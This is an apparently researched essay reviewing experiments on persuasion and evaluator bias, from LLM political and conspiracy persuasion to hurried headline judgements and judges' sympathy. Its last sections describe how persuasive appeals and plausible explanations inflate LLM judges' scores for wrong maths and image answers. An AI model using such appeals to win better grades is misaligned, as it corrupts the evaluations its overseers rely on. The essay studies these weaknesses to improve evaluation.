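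A further experiment tested persuasion aimed at making people act. The LLM Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the LLM by 21.3 pence. The LLM was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants also rated it as more emotionally stirring than the canvassers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of information from that of emotion.

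### Whether the truth has an advantage

We can't convert a ten-point change in opinion into a number of wrong verdicts. There is no answer key for whether Britain should adopt a policy, and someone who hears ten good arguments for it ought to move a little, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake. An evaluator also usually has to accept or reject an answer, and a ten-point rise in confidence may reverse that verdict if it starts at 45% but not if it starts at 60%.

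When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the LLMs' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is good for politics but doesn't help AI training. A rater gives a verdict minutes after reading the output, when the effect is largest, and the developer can keep using that verdict after the rater's opinion has changed back.

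Conspiracy theories bear more directly on correctness, since most of them are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so if people were good at recognizing the better case, arguing against the theories should have worked much better than arguing for them.

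On average, the LLM changed belief by similar amounts whether it argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. For ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. In both experiments, participants thought that the LLM gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted the theory, but the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the LLM that argued against.

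The truth had two advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants also wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after they heard the case for it, with any of the four LLMs. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they pass on to others than about what they privately believe. In signal detection terms, they may apply a stricter criterion when their reputation is at stake. Raters might do the same if they had to defend their verdicts, but most are anonymous to the people who use their work.

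Costello and colleagues also told the LLM to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. The increase was small partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the LLM failed to do so and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as ordinary GPT-4o's.

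It managed this with claims that were mostly true. It picked out suggestive facts, left out the context, or placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Kovařík and Carey found the same weakness in feature debate. Checking an output claim by claim therefore helps against invented facts but much less against selective ones, because detecting selection requires knowing what the output left out.

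An opponent could supply the missing facts, and one part of the experiment suggests that this can work. After the LLM had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But this was much easier than winning a debate, because the researchers' authority backed the correction and the LLM that had made the false claims could not reply.

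The choice of system mattered too. The last experiment used four LLMs that were among the most advanced at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theories as instructed and raised belief in them by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Belief fell mainly because GPT-5.2 would not argue for the theories, not because the audience recognised that its arguments were misleading.

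### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Of these persuasion studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an evaluator's task. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the detective debates, gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

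People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had weaker effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Signal detection theory can help show what kind of change this was. We can treat each quiz taker as accepting or rejecting the answer the persuader recommends, and calculate discriminability (*d′*) and the decision criterion (*c*) from the group averages. For people who worked alone, the table shows how often they would have chosen the recommended answers without persuasion.

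| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the recommendations are right | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 37.6% | 70.2% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 68.8% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

The persuaders made people more willing to accept whatever answer they recommended, Claude more so than the paid humans, but hardly changed people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability). These values are approximate because group averages can hide differences between individuals. Still, they suggest that one-sided persuasion mainly shifts people's willingness to accept an answer (the criterion), even though the quiz takers were paid for accuracy.

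With practice, people became harder to mislead. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 points more often than human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People kept accepting its right answers nearly as often as before, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

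Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that people followed Claude's recommendations less often after staying at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no similar drop with human persuaders. Evaluators who already know some of the answers can apparently learn from them how far to trust a system on the rest. If this holds outside a quiz, developers could mix questions with known answers into a rater's work. Evaluators can't learn this way on tasks where they can't check anything.

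A second experiment, with the LLM DeepSeek v3, found the same vulnerability. Compared with people working alone, participants were 17.5 points less accurate when the model argued for wrong answers and 8.3 points more accurate when it argued for right ones.

In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question while the human persuaders wrote about 14, and it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which linguists call maximizers. When the statistical analysis included both word count and maximizers, maximizers accounted for part of Claude's advantage and word count did not. Cautious words such as "maybe" made no measurable difference. People agreed more when the emotional tone was more positive, but Claude and the human persuaders did not differ in tone, so tone can't explain why Claude did better.

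Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their political conversations and did not find it. Their LLMs used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders but persuaded more. DeepSeek also fits the theory poorly, since it used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Confident wording may persuade more in a quick exchange about trivia, where there is little room for a long list of facts. But none of these researchers varied the wording alone, so maximizers may only accompany whatever does persuade people.

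### Friendly tone and a button for checking

Friendliness has no bearing on whether a medical claim is true, which makes it a simpler case than a long list of facts. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested its effect on 477 people who used an AI assistant that gave out misinformation. Some used a conversational version and others a plainer one. According to a general-audience summary in Digital Trends, the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually, as a person would. One of its false health claims was that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

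People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't recognize emotions. A conversational manner makes people less likely to assume this about the assistant, which removes a reason to doubt it. This resembles the display of good will in Aristotle's persuasion through character.

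The experiment also tested whether checking the assistant's claims works as a safeguard. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a button indicating that they could, some had to check, and some could choose. Those who checked found the information less credible. Digital Trends reported that the button alone had almost no effect and that only half of the people who had the choice used it.

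Since the assistant was spreading misinformation, any loss of trust was an improvement. A good safeguard would also have to preserve people's trust in true answers, and we can't tell from a drop in credibility whether people had become more discerning or only more doubtful. The low rate of voluntary checking is a problem mainly for ordinary users, who can skip the step. A developer who pays raters can require them to check before they give a verdict, though each answer then takes longer.

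## Experiments on hurried and emotional judgement

Evaluators often have little time to check an answer. Psychologists usually explain hurried judgement with the two-route account of persuasion, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. People who are able and willing to think about a message take the central route and judge it by the quality of its arguments. People who can't or won't think hard take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as who is speaking or how they themselves feel. A confident tone or an expert manner would be such a cue, so the account predicts that hurried evaluators will be influenced more by rhetoric and less by an answer's merits.

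Arie Kruglanski and colleagues doubt that people use separate processes for arguments and cues. They think people apply the same if-then reasoning to both, an objection Albarracin and Wyer (2001) discuss in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*. "If an expert recommends it, it is probably right" is also an inference, and an easier one than working through the expert's evidence. On this view, a hurried evaluator still reasons, but from whatever information is quickest to use.

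### Distraction and the strength of arguments

Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had tested the central idea in 1976 by using distraction to stop people from thinking. Participants heard strong or weak arguments for a cut in tuition fees. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook summary, reports that mildly distracted people agreed with the proposal when the arguments were strong and disagreed when they were weak. For highly distracted people, the strength of the arguments made no difference, so distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so.

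This apparent loss of discriminability was in separating strong arguments from weak ones, not true claims from false ones. For example, Albarracin and Wyer's newsletters, adapted from Petty and Cacioppo's materials, argued that a university should introduce comprehensive exams, which test students on their whole course of study. A strong version claimed that the exams would raise graduates' starting salaries, while a weak version claimed that they would improve students' performance by making them more anxious.

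Readers can see that the anxiety argument is poor just by thinking about it. They can't check the salary claim that way, and if it were false, readers who concentrated would probably be more likely to believe it than distracted readers. Whether attention helps people evaluate AI outputs should therefore depend on how the output is wrong. Attention helps them reject a visibly bad argument in impressive wording, but it may make them more likely to accept a false claim that sounds like a good reason.

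### The evaluator's own mood

Emotion can come from the evaluator's earlier mood or from the output itself. Albarracin and Wyer studied the effect of mood.

In the first of their three experiments, 83 psychology students wrote a letter to a friend about something that had made them extremely happy or extremely angry. To reinforce the mood, the happy group then drank a small cup of cola and the angry group drank bitter tonic water. The students had five minutes to read a newsletter once, with either four strong or four weak arguments for the exams. Some heard quiet coffee-shop noise as they read, while others also heard a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student.

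Albarracin and Wyer measured how the students reached their opinions with a standard formula:

attitude = *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *b* is how likely the person thinks a consequence is, from 0 to 10, and *e* is how good or bad it would be, from −5 to +5. Suppose a student gives higher salaries a likelihood of 6 and a value of +4, and extra work a likelihood of 9 and a value of −3. The total is 24 − 27 = −3, so the student is slightly against the exams. If a strong argument raises the likelihood of higher salaries to 8, the total becomes 32 − 27 = +5, and the student is now in favour.

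Across the three experiments, students who could concentrate tended to judge how likely each consequence was, then how desirable it was, and then form an overall attitude. Distracted students relied more on their mood, which shaped their attitude to the exams. That attitude then influenced how likely and desirable they thought the consequences were. For example, a cheerful, distracted student might judge higher salaries to be likely because the exams already seem like a good idea.

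When Albarracin and Wyer gave people more time to think, distraction no longer reduced the effect of argument strength, and mood had less influence. This is fairly direct evidence that more time reduces the effect of something unrelated to an argument's merits. The groups were small, though, with only 8 to 13 people in each combination of mood, argument strength and distraction in the first experiment.

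The reversed order also affects a common check on raters, which is to ask them for reasons. If a rater's verdict came first and shaped the beliefs that support it, the rater can sincerely give those beliefs as reasons, and the explanation won't show that a mood produced them.

In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, an article in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that her training as a new judge covered fast and slow thinking and the effects of being hungry or tired. She doesn't say whether the training changed anyone's rulings.

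### Headlines judged quickly and then again

Judging true and false claims is closer to an evaluator's work than judging a campaign for exams. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 people online and showed each person 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half were true and half were false, and each group had equal numbers that suited Republicans and Democrats. Participants said whether each headline accurately described something that had happened.

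About 600 of the participants judged every headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, the average time that people in an earlier test had needed to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they answered. The second time, they had no time limit and no dots to remember. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, without time pressure.

With time to think, people accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The ratio between the odds of accepting a true headline and the odds of accepting a false one became about 1.4 times as large (Bago and colleagues report an increase of 0.36 on a log-odds scale, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). For example, someone who at first accepted 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones might, on reflection, still accept 60% of the true ones but only about 23% of the false ones. In a separate test with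 623 people and politically neutral headlines, the ratio became about 1.6 times as large.

If people had merely become stricter, they would have rejected more true headlines too. Time to think therefore improved discriminability.

The experiment can't separate the effect of hurry from that of the memory task, because participants gave their first answers under both. A person with seven seconds and nothing else to remember may do better. The headlines also contained no argument, so thinking about them meant comparing a short claim with what one already knew. An evaluator without relevant knowledge can't use extra time this way.

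Bago and colleagues designed the experiment partly to test the main argument against giving people more time, which is that people use careful thought to defend what they already believe, so they rationalize more when they think more. Dan Kahan and colleagues had found that people who are good with numbers disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control than other people do. If deliberation causes such disagreement, participants should have shown a stronger preference for headlines that suited their own party in their second answers than in their first.

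They favoured such headlines equally strongly both times. The estimated change was 0.004 on the log-odds scale, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17. This is good evidence that a little more thought about a headline does not increase partisan bias. It is weaker evidence about long AI outputs, because a persuasive answer, unlike a headline, supplies reasons that evaluators can use to rationalize a conclusion they already like.

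A hasty first answer also affected the second. When headlines were neutral or went against people's politics, those who had first answered in a hurry were worse at telling true from false in their second answers than people who had judged only once, without hurry. Some websites collect a quick thumbs-up and then let the user reconsider, but this evidence suggests that reconsidering would remove only part of the harm from the quick verdict.

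### AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how hurry affects people who receive advice from an AI system. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens, each with its own symptoms and treatment rules. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. Anyone could find the best medicine by working through the rules, but this took about a minute.

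The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a one-line explanation that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. They could take longer than 60 seconds, but the second timer then turned red. The last column of the table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

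| When people saw the advice | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Agreement with flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Before answering | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before answering | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After answering | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After answering | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised agreement with flawed advice by 18 percentage points. Since 40% of the advice was flawed, people accepted about seven more bad recommendations in every hundred answers. Scores still hardly fell, because the advice was right more often than not and half of the flawed recommendations earned half a point. Time pressure lowered scores far more for people who worked without advice, so trusting the AI was a sensible way to save time.

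It would be less sensible with a worse system. If 80% of the recommendations were flawed and people followed them at the same rates, hurrying would lead people to accept about 14 more flawed recommendations per hundred answers, instead of seven more.

Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with good advice, so we can't tell whether hurry changed how readily people accepted advice in general or made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

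An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 159 people each worked both with and without timers, gave weaker results. Agreement with flawed advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. The comparison was probably blurred because people who had worked with timers kept up the pace after the timers were gone. This suggests that lifting a deadline halfway through a session may not restore the care paid raters took before the deadline.

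Swaroop and colleagues explain the effect of hurry by anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see, adjust it with effort, and stop adjusting sooner when hurried. They cite Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people given more time anchored less on an AI's recommendation. But hurry does not always make people rely more on an AI. In a study by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues also describe, people answered first and then reconsidered after seeing the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it.

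These results would make sense if hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have, which is the AI's when the advice comes at the start and their own when it comes later. Asking evaluators to answer before they see the AI's answer may therefore be a safeguard, and Swaroop and colleagues found signs that it helps people who often follow flawed advice. Among the half of participants who did so most often, accuracy on hard questions under time pressure was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other half were not significantly more accurate when the advice came later, and they worked more slowly. The analysis was exploratory and covered only part of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

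The safeguard also works only if the evaluator can produce an answer. A programmer can decide how to fix a bug before reading an AI's proposed fix, but a lay rater can't write a medical diagnosis to compare with the AI's. It doesn't help with open-ended work such as an essay, where the evaluator has no single answer to commit to.

Neither Swaroop and colleagues nor Bago and colleagues varied how persuasive the wording was, so their results don't show that hurry makes rhetoric more effective. Albarracin and Wyer came closer to testing this. They found that distraction gave participants' moods more influence, and those moods, like rhetoric, had nothing to do with the merits of what was being judged, though they came from the reader rather than the text.

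### Sympathy among professional judges

The other kind of emotional influence comes from the material itself. Courts are a good place to study it because judges must often ignore certain facts by law. In experiments published in 2015, Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked more than 1,800 American judges to rule on short hypothetical cases. Some judges read about a likeable litigant and others about an unlikeable one, though the difference was legally irrelevant. In one case, judges were more likely to cancel a credit-card debt if the debtor had used the card to care for a sick relative than if the debtor had used it for a spring break holiday.

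Short cases may exaggerate such effects by leaving judges little else to go on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave about 30 federal judges a realistic file and 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. The appeal depended on one easily understood legal issue. The researchers varied whether the defendant in each judge's file was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a weak precedent (an earlier decision on the same issue) supported the lower court.

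The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors who saw the design had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Nearly an hour with a simple legal question was not enough to keep sympathy out of these judges' decisions. Extra time probably helps more with an error that the evaluator can discover by thinking than with a feeling that the evaluator doesn't notice or doesn't regard as an error. The written reasons also raise the same problem as in Albarracin and Wyer's experiments, because a developer who read those reasons would have concluded that the judges were arguing about law.

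But the sample was small, with about 15 judges for each defendant. With groups of that size, a difference of 45 percentage points has a margin of error of at least 30 points, so the true effect could be far smaller.

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a later experiment, with a preregistered analysis, in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. Unlike the 2016 experiment, it found no evidence that sympathy mattered. It found at best weak evidence that the law did. With about 30 judges for each version of the parties, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in 2016, but it could easily have missed one of 15 points. The car accident may also have aroused less feeling than the war crime in the 2016 case.

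The likeliest conclusion is that sympathy sways some professional judges in some cases, by less than the 2016 figure suggests. Eric Posner, a law professor who has compared human judges with AI models, described the influence in a 2026 lecture as one "at the margins", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

### The same appeal before a language model

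Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to the LLM GPT-4o, with the same two defendants and the same variation in precedent. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges' decisions had shown the opposite pattern.

GPT-4o behaved much like law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who also followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Tech.co's *Study*, a news article, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%.

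Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to take sympathy into account. Neither approach worked, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the LLM Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

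This result does not show that LLM judges are immune to emotion. It comes from one case and from GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. The original experiment was also well known before GPT-4o was trained, so the training data may have included discussions of it. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), which tested whether sympathetic victims and prestigious jobs affect LLMs' sentencing, altered the cases it took from earlier research to guard against this.

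The legal setting matters too. Posner suggested in his lecture that AI models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges explain their decisions by rules and leave out their sympathies. A model trained on such opinions has thousands of examples of setting a defendant's misfortunes aside. An LLM judge that grades a chatbot's answers usually works from a short list of criteria, without comparable examples of what to ignore. The sympathy in this experiment was also for a person described in the file, which is different from a plea in an AI output for its own good grade.

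### When emotion is relevant to the verdict

Posner and Saran see a drawback in GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They add that GPT-4o decided nearly as students do, and reason that it must therefore be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

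The comparison with students assumes that experience teaches judges when to let sympathy count, but experience may only teach them that they can get away with it. The first explanation fits poorly with the judges' written reasons, because a judge who consciously chose mercy over a rule would have had something to say about the defendant. Legal convention might have discouraged judges from saying it, but nobody can review a departure from the rule if the judge doesn't admit to it.

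Still, evaluators are sometimes supposed to take emotion into account. In a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy about experiments on sympathy among trial judges, researchers point out that a judge has to consider a defendant's background when passing sentence. Pity for someone with a terrible childhood may then draw the judge's attention to a legally relevant fact, though the same pity would be out of place in deciding whether that person had signed a contract.

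Similarly, a rater's emotions are relevant to judging some AI outputs but not others. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how a rater feels about it. But if a chatbot answers a bereaved person with a brisk list of funeral costs, a rater's discomfort is useful evidence that the answer is bad, and an evaluator who felt nothing might miss the problem. Telling raters to disregard their emotions would therefore help them judge the proof but could make them worse at judging the chatbot's answer. A more precise instruction would be to identify what in the output caused the feeling and then decide whether it bears on the task, although the judges' silence about the defendants suggests that people may not always be able to identify the cause.

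Following rules is a clear advantage where the rules determine the answer. Posner described another experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

The same reliance on authority might be a weakness in an evaluator of AI outputs. GPT-4o gave great weight to a precedent that Spamann and Klöhn had chosen to be weak and that human judges almost entirely ignored. The University of Chicago Law School reports that courts are receiving a growing number of filings in which AI-generated text cites cases that don't exist. If an LLM judge gives invented sources similar weight, citing one could lead it to approve a wrong answer, even if an appeal to sympathy would not.

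## Experiments on automated judges

GPT-4o ignored a defendant's character when it decided a court appeal, but an AI output can also contain a plea for a good grade or a claim that an expert has approved it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested these two tactics and five others on LLM judges that mark mathematics. Mathematics suits the test because persuasion doesn't change whether a calculation is correct.

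### Appeals added to wrong solutions

The researchers took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), ranging from elementary arithmetic to university statistics. GPT-4o wrote a wrong solution to each problem, and the researchers checked that its reasoning was coherent and easy to follow. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an appeal. The table covers the four judges in the paper's main comparison on all six benchmarks, so there are 24 cases for each appeal.

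| Appeal | Aristotle's means of persuasion | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity: the writer took trouble and asks for fairness in return | Emotion | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Consistency: the judge approved similar work before | Argument | 22 | +3.2% |
| Identity: approval fits the judge's role | Character | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority: an expert has checked the work | Character | 18 | +1.5% |
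| Flattery: the judge is perceptive | Emotion | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority: most people agree | Argument | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity: the work has faults but cost great effort | Emotion | 7 | −1.0% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, includes the cases where the score fell. Hwang and colleagues average only the cases where it rose, so their paper reports an increase of 0.89% for pity. They also count any rise as a success and report no significance test. If the appeals did nothing, we would expect about 12 rises in 24, so chance is unlikely to explain 23 or 22, even though the cases share the same problems. Majority and pity show no sign of a general effect. Pity may have done badly because the writer admitted faults in the solution, which a judge could reasonably hold against it.

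The typical effect is small, averaging about 1% across all seven appeals, or less than 0.04 of a point on a solution that scored 3.5. The largest rise among the four judges was 8.0%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19. One very small model, with a billion parameters, raised its average score by 53% when solutions included a claim of expert approval, but that benchmark had only 40 problems. On the other five benchmarks, the same claim raised the model's scores by at most 5%.

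Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable. This is only partly true of GPT-4o, whose scores rose in just 14 of 42 cases and fell by 0.7% on average. Claims of majority agreement lowered its scores on every benchmark, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. Appeals to pity and claims of expert approval each lowered them on five of the six. Appeals to reciprocity and consistency still raised its scores in most cases, so GPT-4o seems to have been misled more by subtle appeals than by crude ones.

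Small changes in score can matter when a judge compares two answers. In a further test with 100 problems, the model Qwen 2.5 14B chose the better of two solutions or declared a tie. One solution won 36% of the comparisons when neither contained an appeal. Adding an appeal to it raised that share to between 40.5% and 42% for five of the six appeals in the published table, while the sixth, pity, made no real difference. The other solution's share of wins hardly changed, so the appeals mostly turned ties into wins. A developer who trains on such comparisons would record a preference where the judge would otherwise have declared a tie.

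Appeals also raised scores more when combined. The strongest of the 21 possible pairs raised the same judge's scores by about 8% on average, compared with about 2% for the stronger of its two appeals alone.

The newest of these judges dates from April 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced the 8% rise, was already outdated by then. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about judges in use in late 2026. The experiment also used only wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the appeals made the judges more lenient in general or worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

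The judges' scores before any appeal was added may be the more important result. Wrong solutions averaged between about 2.5 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some of this credit was defensible, because the judges had to score clarity and completeness as well as correctness. Still, a coherent wrong solution earned far more from its reasoning than it could gain from any appeal.

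### Ordinary explanations of wrong answers

Cai and colleagues measured how the reasoning itself affects a judge's verdict. Their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), tests multimodal judges, which are LLMs that accept images as well as text. The questions are about medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there, so a judge can check an answer by looking at the image.

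GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges from five model families saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key. They chose one of four verdicts, from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. Sometimes the answer stood alone. In other versions it came with an explanation of 80 to 100 words, which took one of three forms:

- **A plain explanation**, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards to justify the answer.
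- **The original reasoning**, which the model produced together with the answer.
- **A persuasive rewriting** of that reasoning, using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

The rejection rates below are averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns show the discriminability and decision criterion calculated from those averages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
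|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

A plain explanation cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a persuasive one by 12.5. To see what kind of change this was, we can turn the rejection rates into acceptance rates. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, which gives

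*d′* = *z*(0.767) − *z*(0.576) = 0.729 − 0.192 = 0.54

*c* = −½ (0.729 + 0.192) = −0.46

With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, which gives

*d′* = 1.146 − 0.533 = 0.61

*c* = −½ (1.146 + 0.533) = −0.84

The criterion moved by 0.38 towards acceptance, while discriminability rose by less than 0.1. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. This gave a criterion shift of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50) and a change in discriminability of +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26), so the explanations may have slightly helped or harmed discriminability. Cai and colleagues call the shift towards acceptance "plausibility capture".

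People in the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed in the same way.

Most of this effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points on average because the judges also accepted more right answers. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, even became more accurate overall while accepting more wrong answers.

The shift does affect the accuracy a developer would estimate from these judges. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 47% of the questions correctly. Based on the judges' average acceptance rates, a developer would have estimated its score at about 67% when the judges saw only the answers and about 78% when they also saw plain explanations. A system that explains its answers would thus look about 12 points better than one that gives the same answers without explanation.

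Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation. Part of this is noise, since judges reversed 10% of such verdicts when the accompanying text contained no information about the question, but the remaining difference is large.

### Plausibility and eloquence

Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out why the explanations won acceptance. The first was vacuous text that described a careful examination of the image without mentioning anything in it. This text made the judges slightly stricter, so they were not just responding to the presence of an explanation. Chen and colleagues had found that some judges reacted similarly to long accounts of checks performed.

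In the second control, the explanation belonged to a different question of the same type. The judges rejected 74.5% of wrong answers but also 54.0% of right ones, more than twice the usual rate. They were instructed to judge whether the final answer was correct, and an irrelevant explanation does not make a right answer wrong. The judges apparently checked whether the explanation fit the answer instead of checking the answer against the image.

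Rhetoric made almost no difference to how much the explanations lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers. Three LLMs rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 to 5. Averages for the 41 techniques ran from 1.84 to 2.97, all above the 1.52 for plain explanations, so the rewriting had added rhetoric. But these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the drop in rejection. Threats, rated the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while packing in information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The judges also disagreed about which techniques worked best.

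Emotion and urgency added nothing either. Explanations rewritten to create time pressure lowered rejection of wrong answers by 12.9 points, about as much as a plain explanation did. Appeals to negative emotion lowered it by 13.5 points, and appeals to positive emotion by 9.1, the smallest effect of any technique.

These results concern only urgent *wording*, since telling an LLM judge to hurry doesn't reduce its time to think. Having it give a verdict without writing out its reasoning is closer to real time pressure. The JUPE judges mostly worked this way, at the lowest reasoning settings their developers offered. When six of the open models (those that anyone can download) reasoned step by step before their verdicts, a plain explanation still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 without reasoning. With reasoning, they also rated wrong answers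 higher even without an explanation. Reasoning therefore helped these models little, though stronger ones might use it better.

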